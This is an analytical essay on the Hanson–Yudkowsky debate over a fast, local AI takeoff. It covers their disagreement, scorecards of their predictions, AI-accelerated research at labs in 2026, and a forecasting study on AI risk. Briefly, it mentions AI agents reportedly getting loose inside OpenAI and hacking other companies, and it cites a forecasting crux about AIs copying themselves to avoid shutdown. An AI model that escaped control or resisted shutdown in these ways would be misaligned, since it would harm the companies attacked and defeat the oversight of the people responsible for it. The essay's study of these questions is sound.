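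According to Hanson, Yudkowsky thought the essential thing was a change in the basic structure of the world's best "optimization process", and his main examples were the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. If those are the right cases, every change of this kind on record has had enormous effects, although there have been only two. On Hanson's own list of cases, new factors rarely have such effects. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on which list is used, and counting past cases cannot settle which list is right.

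Hanson answered that the categories should come from a community of researchers who had tested them on related problems. He thought most of the categories for this subject should come from the study of economic growth, until people saw AIs improve themselves substantially. This is a sensible default, but Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would differ from anything economists had studied. He could fairly object that Hanson's choice of field also determined who would judge the question.

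Each man was still misdescribing the other. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson thought the future he predicted was "so absolutely inevitable" that it wasn't worth fighting. A year earlier, Hanson had told an audience that Yudkowsky might be right and should keep working on it. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which a cheap, unnoticed AI might become able to take over the world in "a weekend", although Yudkowsky had told him in December 2008 that two years would be fast enough.

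Their readers picked up at least one such confusion. Kaj Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, from January 2013, gives Hanson's probability of a sudden takeoff as less than 1% and adds that Yudkowsky "puts the probability at more than 10%". The second figure was Hanson's guess about Yudkowsky's view, but the summary, published in a book from Yudkowsky's own institute, presents it as Yudkowsky's estimate.

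### New arguments, 2013 to 2017

In his 2013 technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky made his most careful attempt to move the argument away from analogies. He asked what returns a mind gets from working to improve itself. If each improvement makes possible another at least as large, the growth sustains itself, much as a nuclear chain reaction does when each fission sets off at least one more. If each improvement yields less than the last, the process may peter out. Yudkowsky looked for evidence about these returns in human evolution, computer chess and the history of computing. He proposed that each side write down its model of the returns, then say which models it thought history had already ruled out.

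Yudkowsky also addressed Hanson's main point. He argued that although knowledge breeds more knowledge, the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders and poorer countries can import it cheaply. By contrast, the genes that made our ancestors smarter never reached the chimpanzees, who fell further behind. The question was then whether AI projects would be more like countries or species.

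Hanson had said something similar at Jane Street, where he explained that humans displaced their rivals because species had little way to share what they had with one another. So the report sharpened the disagreement and offered a way to work on it, but it didn't answer Hanson's claim that innovations leak from one AI project to another. Whether they do depends on how companies and laboratories behave, and chimpanzee evolution is weak evidence about that.

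Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought Bostrom had analysed the consequences of a foom thoroughly but had given hardly any argument for expecting one. He noticed that many impressive people had praised the book, which made him look like the one who was mistaken, and he asked readers to explain where he was going wrong. The agreement norm tells people in roughly this position to reconsider. Hanson kept his old view.

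In October 2017 they had a short exchange about AlphaGo Zero, and each man fitted the program's success into the view he already held. The program, built by the company DeepMind, had learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and had become stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had thrown away centuries of human knowledge about the game and played better as a result. He added that he would have lost money betting against such speed, because reality had turned out more extreme than he was on the "Yudkowsky–Hanson spectrum". Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed.

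### The people Yudkowsky would defer to

A few weeks later Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to do better than the experts. *Book Review* (2017), a Slate Star Codex essay of 30 November, calls it, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". In a chapter against "modest epistemology", Yudkowsky returned to the modesty argument he had first attacked in 2006. He again accepted the agreement theorems, but this time also described a case in which he thought he had been obliged to give way.

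The case was a disagreement between Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon, who later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script that volunteers could follow at local meetings. Salamon thought they should improvise a session and see what happened. He explained his reasons, and she understood them but still disagreed. He decided that in a situation like this he was more likely to be right. After about two months of work, the script failed badly.

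Yudkowsky concluded that Salamon was at least as good as he was at judging which of two people was thinking more clearly, a skill Hanson calls meta-rationality. He did not conclude that she was usually right, or right more often than he was. He decided that with her, the conditions for something like Cowen and Hanson's version of the theorem were actually met, whereas in most disputes people only pretend they are. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her when both know they disagree, especially if she has heard his reasons.

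Yudkowsky extended "a similar courtesy" to Bostrom, who had recognised three years before him that aligning AI with human interests was important. Yudkowsky had once been sure that Bostrom was wasting his time in academia, but Bostrom went on to found a successful research institute there. Yudkowsky still reconsidered Bostrom's idea of a question-answering AI from time to time, as he had in 2008.

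The chapter mentions Hanson as one of the theorem's authors, but doesn't include him among the people to whom Yudkowsky would extend the courtesy. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that he trusted Hanson, but not enough to go into a room and stay there until they agreed. The stories about Salamon and Bostrom suggest why this hadn't changed. In both, Yudkowsky backed his own judgment over someone else's, and events soon proved him wrong. The dispute with Hanson offered no such test within two months. If Yudkowsky needed that kind of surprise before he would treat someone as an equal, a disagreement about the distant future was very unlikely to provide it.

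In the chapter, Yudkowsky also attacked modesty as a general rule. As he roughly described it, you place yourself in a broad class, such as people who think they reason better than average, and assume that you are wrong as often as its members are, whatever else you know about yourself. He objected that you should then think there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep now, because that is how often people who don't think they are dreaming are in fact dreaming. By the same rule, the first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since people who believed themselves far cleverer than any human had so far all been wrong.

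This is a good argument against that rule, but Hanson never proposed it. He and Cowen had told people to look for signs of self-deception in themselves and their opponents, which is the sort of further information the rule forbids. Yudkowsky's own list of reasons to trust himself included knowing Bayes' rule and having practised methods for avoiding common biases. He and Hanson disagreed about whether signs like these have any value.

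### Hanson's answer

Hanson reviewed the book in *Why Be Contrarian?* and described it as two books in one. He highly recommended the larger one, which explains how individuals can often improve on the advice of experts who work in badly designed institutions. He thought the smaller one largely failed to explain why readers could hope to pick the right side when experts disagree.

Hanson noted that Yudkowsky accepted his summary of the theory and had applied it to two associates, but seemed to have a low opinion of the meta-rationality of the other seven billion people. Hanson granted that some people may be much better judges than others, and that they may see real signs of it. But he said Yudkowsky had offered no evidence that his signs work in practice, or that people differ enough to justify disagreements as large as his. He added that someone who takes a side among experts has to be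 more meta-rational than the experts on the other side, not just more than the average person.

A reader of Yudkowsky's chapter had similarly suggested that he enter one of the forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies to find out how good his judgment was. Another reader replied that the best forecasters in such tournaments beat ordinary participants year after year, so at least some people can know that they are better than average. Averaging their forecasts usually does better still, which supports modesty. But these tournaments mostly concern events a few months or years ahead, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to a question such as foom.

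Hanson's best guess was that Yudkowsky thought he and his associates were only moderately cleverer than other people but cared much more about the truth. Hanson called this "a familiar story from a great many sides in a great many disputes". He wrote that most of the people who tell it must be wrong, though a few may be right. He still saw how to tell whether you have overlooked signs of your own poor judgment as "the big open question in the rationality of disagreement".

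He then made an exception for people trying hard to make a big advance, who may do best to assume that they are better judges than others, at least within the subject where they might make it. The exception fits Yudkowsky, who was trying to make a big advance in AI. So on the subject that had divided them since 2008, Hanson's advice would let Yudkowsky think as though he were right, whether or not he had good grounds for it. The advice is about how to do useful research, and following it doesn't make the resulting probabilities more accurate. Hanson didn't mention the foom debate in the post or ask how the test applied to his own side of it.

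### Yudkowsky's "ur-failure"

Yudkowsky spoke most bluntly about his part in the debate in a 2021 online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published as a transcript. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too much on one powerful idea, recursive self-improvement, and had neglected the messier ways AI might progress before it could improve itself. Yudkowsky said that his views had shifted a lot because of AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo Zero) and the rise of deep learning, in which programs learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules that engineers write.

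Yudkowsky thought his mistake had been to concentrate on his strongest argument against Hanson's objections and miss the possibility that the objections would fail earlier for a duller reason. He said, roughly, that few people in 2008 expected that someone could throw 10,000 specialised chips at a problem "and actually get progress". He maintained that his argument about self-improvement was still sound, but that other things were also true and happened first.

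Yudkowsky then said that his "ur-failure", the one at the root of the others, was "letting myself be influenced by the whole audience", which had treated Hanson's case with great respect. He had asked himself how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, but not how reality might differ from his own beliefs "in either direction". He said he might have thought about the subject that turned out to matter if he had been arguing with someone who expected AI to move faster than he did.

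Yudkowsky was explaining a bad forecast, not why he and Hanson never agreed, but his explanation bears on that question too. It could be read as a rejection of modesty, since he regretted paying so much attention to what other people found plausible, though a believer in the agreement theorems could accept the part about "either direction." As in Hal Finney's coin example, two people who combine their evidence can end up outside the range of their first estimates. Yudkowsky had treated the dispute as a line with Hanson at one end and himself at the other, so the only error he looked for was being too far from Hanson.

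Yudkowsky's memory of the audience may also have been shaped partly by his position in the argument. At Jane Street, the only time anyone counted, more people started on his side than on Hanson's, and Hanson thought of himself as the contrarian. People can take an argument seriously without accepting it, and Yudkowsky may have been thinking of the blog's readers. Still, each man seems to have remembered himself as arguing against the majority.

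Ngo partly disputed the distinction between a wrong argument and a sound argument about the wrong subject. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's case had needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along to make self-improvement less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and said that he had since learned to state such premises.

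Yudkowsky kept the core of his old view. He told Ngo he had always meant that self-improvement would take an AI far beyond human ability, not that it would first get the AI to human level. He said that if people lose control of a sufficiently smart AI, "it will FOOM".

### Since 2023

Hanson restated his view in a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had estimated that it would double every week to every month, so his later wording is a little more cautious, but he still described a whole economy speeding up together.

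In 2024 Hanson had a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and largely shares Yudkowsky's fears. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira reported a consensus among listeners that the debate was good, but also a complaint that it seemed more like an interview because he had spent so much of it asking Hanson about his worldview. A commenter on the same post wrote that Hanson expects advanced AI to be more than 50 years away. This is someone else's reading of Hanson, and it deserves the same caution as Hanson's 2008 reading of Yudkowsky.

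Yudkowsky's side had meanwhile moved its argument away from locality. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. They would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They still cite AlphaGo Zero's three days as evidence of how fast a machine can pass people. But their central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. That claim doesn't require one project to outgrow the others, so even complete agreement with Hanson about locality wouldn't refute it.

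Yudkowsky made the same case with Nate Soares in their book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson's opinion of the book is hard to find. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions Hanson, but for his view that a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky could have been more interesting. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) looked back on the book's first year (So8res is Soares's username) and reviewed recent events such as AI agents getting loose inside OpenAI and hacking other companies. In 2025 and 2026, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have offered a new explanation of why they had failed to agree.

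| Year | Who | About AI | About the failure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson | Less than 1% for a sudden takeoff by one hand-coded AI | Yudkowsky had not given enough evidence |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | A fast, local rise is "likely"; Hanson reads him as over 10% | Reasons that are hard to convey, and distrust of each other's judgment |
| 2011 | Hanson | A local takeoff is possible, "just not very likely" | Silent |
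| 2011 | Yudkowsky | "Very strong reason" to expect a local explosion | "Really quite embarrassing" |
| 2012 | Yudkowsky | No estimate | Hanson holds to one analogy |
| 2013 | Hanson | Self-redesign by AIs "seems unlikely to generate foom" | Yudkowsky relies on untested concepts |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky | AlphaGo Zero was more extreme than he expected | Defers to Salamon and Bostrom; doesn't name Hanson |
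| 2017 | Hanson | AlphaGo Zero is one more useful tool among many | Yudkowsky has no evidence that he is the better judge |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | A sufficiently smart AI "will FOOM" if people lose control of it | Blames his bad forecast on attention to Hanson's audience |
| 2023 | Hanson | A growth transition in the next few centuries | – |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky, with co-authors | Human-level AI is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence | – |

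Hanson's figure from 2008 is the only number in the table that either man gave for his own view. Yudkowsky has explained part of his reluctance to give numbers. When Ngo asked him how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, he said he didn't find probabilities especially helpful there, and that if he had one he probably wouldn't publish it. When pressed, he said less than 10%. Hanson has long wanted people to settle disagreements through betting markets, where everyone has to act on a price, and in his review of *Inadequate Equilibria* he regretted that Yudkowsky didn't endorse the idea. Hanson thought Yudkowsky valued bets more as a personal virtue than as an institution.

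## Has AI progress since 2008 favoured either side?

Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely attached dates or odds to their claims about AI, so comparing their forecasts requires first extracting them from several hundred pages of argument. In 2023 a member of the LessWrong forum did this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The post scores smaller predictions they made along the way, for which there was by then strong evidence about who was right. It doesn't score foom itself, which hasn't happened.

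### The 2023 scorecard

To avoid cherry-picking, the post's author took every prediction from a single document, the 2013 eBook, and mostly kept to claims that appear there more than once. The author worded each claim so that Yudkowsky was for it and Hanson against it, and asked whether the fifteen years after the debate would have surprised a believer in Hanson more than a believer in Yudkowsky.

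| Claim | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|
| Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of knowledge, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will arrive before ems | Yudkowsky, but both men were very unsure about timing |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| An improvement to one AI project won't help the others much | Hanson, clearly |
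| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little if the architecture is right | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| Simple architectures will work across many subjects | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may never have predicted it |

The author concluded that "Hanson probably does a little better than Yudkowsky", but could see a case for anything from a tie to a much bigger win for Hanson. Hanson won three of the five easier calls, but the two claims about sharing are so similar that they could count as one, which would tie the score at two each. The author also thought the call on computing power mattered a little more than the one on Cyc.

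Readers disputed several of these judgements in the comments. Two would have given the claim about exchanging knowledge to Yudkowsky. One of them thought language models could hardly learn from each other except by training on each other's outputs. The other pointed out that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse very little, which one would not expect from Hanson's view. A third reader thought the author had read Hanson too kindly, and remembered Hanson's view as implying that today's methods couldn't work because every skill would need its own custom engineering.

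On computing power, another reader imagined sending researchers in 2008 either modern chips or the most important papers of the following years, and thought the papers would have helped them more. Someone else argued that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That criticism fits the last two rows of the table well, but Hanson's prediction about Cyc was specific enough to be wrong.

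### Architecture and content

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. It starts by adjusting them to make the network better at predicting human text, one small piece at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other techniques developers use as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from this one simple process.

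AI progress since 2008 has been a long way from what either man hoped for then. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was about architecture, and that architecture was "mostly about deep insights". His institute had been raising money to write a self-improving AI. His "rough estimate" was that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. According to the 2023 post, the computing power used in training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times, and the extra power was nearly always essential to the improvement in AI.

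Yudkowsky could answer that his estimate described what is possible, not what researchers would achieve. He later told Ngo that researchers needed huge computers because of their "cognitive limitations". No one has shown that a human-level mind can't run on an old desktop, so the estimate may still be right. But anyone who had used it to forecast the next fifteen years of AI would have done badly.

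Hanson expected ems to come slightly before AI. His window of two to six decades doesn't open until 2028, but nobody is close to emulating a human brain and AI is far ahead. He also admired Cyc, and wrote that he would "expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge". The leading systems work without it. Yudkowsky had proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He thought it might still be able to count, and that the rest was "bogus".

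Hanson's broader claim, that a machine would have to inherit much of what humanity had accumulated, has done better. Language models train on a large share of everything people have written. The 2023 post's author noticed that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 people for its data section, more than for its architecture. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, as Yudkowsky had stressed, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started.

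One commenter would have given this point to Hanson outright, because the systems of 2023 relied so heavily on imitating human experts. That reason is weaker now because, after the first stage of training, developers put their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training program rewards what works. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code.

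Hanson also expected content to be slow to gather, but he was wrong. A language model takes in far more in one training run than Cyc's staff typed in over decades. Human knowledge turned out to be essential, but the need for it didn't delay developers for long. It also didn't give any of them much of a lead, because so much of the text is public. Hanson was mostly right about content, but we can't infer much from this about whether one project could outgrow the rest.

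Yudkowsky's best claim here is about generality. He told Ngo that he had argued against Hanson that one architecture could cover many subjects, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had supported this more strongly than he expected. He recalled pointing out that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The post's author searched the eBook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky does predict there that an AI with human-level ability in one difficult field could learn many others. That was a good prediction, but it doesn't imply that the AI's design would be simple.

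### Locality

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local because he thought it would be very hard for AIs to share what they learned. Even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts, he wrote, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". The designs he saw at AI conferences were so varied that he could hardly imagine a trade between any two of them. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converges on one.

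Nearly all the leading language models are now transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text alike. This convergence is Hanson's clearest success, because he predicted it from the history of other technologies while Yudkowsky predicted the opposite. Yudkowsky had written that improvements would stay within the project that made them if AI projects still had incompatible architectures when the takeoff came. Because they don't, he has lost one of his reasons for expecting a local takeoff, but he had others, so the convergence doesn't refute it.

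Leads have also been short so far. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, released V4 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek may have understated the gap, but even twice that lag would be no more than a year. In 2008 Hanson found it hard to see how the leading em project could get much more than a year ahead.

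The leading company has changed too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and for a while it dominated the field. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then took the lead. OpenAI's head start of about a year with an important new method therefore didn't give it a lasting lead.

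Followers keep up partly through distillation, training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and design.

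Ideas also flow the other way. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The commenter thought language models could not share knowledge except through their outputs, but that exception turned out to be very large.

This is close to what Hanson predicted, with two differences. He expected developers to trade improvements, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones, so much of the sharing happens without the leading developers' consent. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model's developers still need powerful computers. It can keep a follower close behind the leader but is a poor way to overtake, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could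 leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The companies also keep a good deal secret. When the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic must therefore think its rivals could use what it knows, which supports Hanson on compatibility. But it can also stop them from learning it, at least for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that leading companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate a lead.

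A lead of a few months matters much more if growth is fast. In the two-year foom that Yudkowsky allowed for, Hanson's sixty doublings would come about twelve days apart. A project three months ahead would be about 180 times more capable than its nearest rival, and one six months ahead more than 30,000 times. In that scenario, one company could dominate the world with a lead that leaves its rivals close behind today, unless they could copy much faster than they do now. The evidence on locality therefore favours Hanson fairly strongly for the period so far, but much less strongly for a period of very fast growth.

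The cost of computing works against a different part of Yudkowsky's picture. At Jane Street, people often spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement". A project that needs huge data centres can't easily hide in a basement, and acquiring more of them takes time. But few organisations can afford such data centres, and with fewer competitors, one might more easily get far ahead.

### Self-improvement

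Yudkowsky expected a foom mainly because of the feedback from AIs improving themselves. Hanson doubted that this feedback would do much more for growth than many other innovations had. For most of the years since 2008, people did nearly all AI research, so there was little feedback to observe, though there was some by 2026.

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

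Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour a doubling of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she allowed for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so her final guess was about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times.

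Cotra thought that this could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Such compounding is much like the loop Yudkowsky described. But her model also includes diminishing returns of the kind Hanson would expect, since about ten times the labour yields only twice the progress.

OpenAI has reported a similar trend. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that month that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with measures such as how fast researchers add code or how many experiments they run. A November follow-up, subtitled "The jagged frontier",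 measured how coding agents were speeding up AI research and where their performance was still uneven.

Simple measures of output can mislead. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

The most dramatic figure is for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, taken before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

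This may have little to do with AI improving itself. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then fixed the problem. One of OpenAI's executives had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sudden drop comes mostly from a backlog of ordinary human research. General measures of capability also don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

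nostalgebraist raised a similar doubt about the study of Anthropic. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's later doubling looks much the same, so perhaps it was the same advance in reasoning models arriving a year late. This is a serious objection to using the public trend as evidence of feedback. It is harder to assess against METR's full case, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the material that Anthropic removed.

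If METR is right about the cause, Yudkowsky's 2008 position gains some support, because AI is speeding up AI research inside one company before the rest of the economy has changed much. Hanson's position doesn't lose much, because he too expected machine intelligence to make growth far faster, and the gains have shown up at more than one company. Bayes' rule limits how far Hanson should move. If he thought such an acceleration had a one-in-three chance of happening without a local takeoff, seeing it can at most triple his odds of a takeoff, which would raise his 1% to about 3% at most. To reach 10% from this evidence alone, he would have to have thought the acceleration had at most a one-in-eleven chance of happening without a takeoff.

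### The claims that remain untested

No AI project has outgrown the rest of the world, so the claim that divided the two men most remains untested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when the feedback runs mostly without people, but people still direct the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody knows, either, whether rivals could keep copying a leader whose abilities doubled every few weeks.

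Hanson's large forecast, of a world economy that doubles every week to month, is just as untested. So is his expectation that the leading em project wouldn't get much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because nobody has built an em.

A further problem is that Hanson's 2008 estimate of less than 1% was for a hand-coded AI, and modern networks are not hand-coded in the sense that he and Yudkowsky had in mind. If one of them took over the world next year, it would not count against his estimate as worded. Applying the estimate to any AI that isn't an em is more sensible, but Hanson might then need to raise it simply because AI is arriving first. If his 1% was the chance that AI would arrive before ems and then take off, and he gave the first step a little under an even chance, he was implicitly giving a takeoff a bit over 2% once AI had arrived first.

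A foom that took weeks would quickly show that Yudkowsky was right, but evidence for Hanson can build up only slowly. Each year without a foom counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, because he gave no date: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either", he wrote. Every assessment so far was made before any AI could do research without people directing it.

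## Which explanation of the failure to agree holds up?

Several things could have kept Hanson and Yudkowsky apart, and most of them would have left different traces.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Limits of computation | Slow, patchy movement towards each other |
| Different claims under one name | A gap that shrinks once they define their terms |
| Reputation and emotion | More give in private, or under a false name, than in public |
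| Evidence that is hard to put into words | Arguments that don't persuade, though each man still gives weight to the other's confidence |
| Different priors | A stable gap, however much they tell each other |
| Too little trust in the other's judgment | A stable gap, with each man tracing the other's view to some fault in him |
| Never exchanging and revising estimates | Few figures, and no revised ones |

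Limits on computation are the easiest explanation to set aside. Aaronson's hypothetical agents need an impractically large number of operations because they work out what each remark implies about everything the speaker might know. Hanson and Yudkowsky never got far enough to have that problem, and tripling odds of 1 to 99 is simple arithmetic. Computation may still have mattered indirectly, because neither man could calculate what the other's opinion implied, so each had to rely on a rough sense of how reliable the other was.

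Confusion about the claim itself probably explains more of the disagreement. If Hanson's 1% allowed for the chance that ems would come first, he may have been giving the takeoff itself about 2%. If Yudkowsky's 10% was for the takeoff alone, their odds would then differ by a factor of about 5 instead of 11. But when they cleared up some of their confusions in December 2008, neither revised a number, and they still disagreed about whether the growth would be local.

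Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly about causes and forecasts, not about values, which the rule against agreeing to disagree doesn't cover. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, reaches the same conclusion about the two sides of that dispute.

### A better-organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a much more careful debate about AI in April and May 2023. The subject was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, rather than local takeoff. The institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines the term in a way that leaves little room for people to mean different things by it. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stays under a trillion dollars a year,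 or the population under a million, for at least a million years.

The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of extinction from AI. Eleven were "skeptics", who had put it below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%.

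For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on a forum built for the project. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
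|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The odds implied by the two groups' median forecasts differed by a factor of about 333 at the start and about 208 at the end. Measured in coin tosses, the gap went from a little over eight heads in a row to a little under eight.

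The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

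The groups were much closer on a broader question, the probability of a range of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky differed in much the same way, with Hanson arguing from records of past growth and Yudkowsky from the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

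Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the published report uses aliases, so nobody had much public reputation to protect. A large disagreement about AI can therefore persist even without hurry, vague terms or pride, though these may still have made the 2008 disagreement worse. Pride is hard to test directly for Hanson and Yudkowsky, because there is little private discussion to compare with their public debate. Yudkowsky did admit publicly, in 2017 and again in 2021, that he had misjudged how AI would develop. But both admissions moved him further from Hanson's position, so he conceded nothing to Hanson by making them.

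The study is an imperfect test of the rule against agreeing to disagree, because the organisers chose people for their opposed views and asked them to look for questions that might change their minds, not to treat one another's estimates as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. Elsewhere, collaborations between opponents have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

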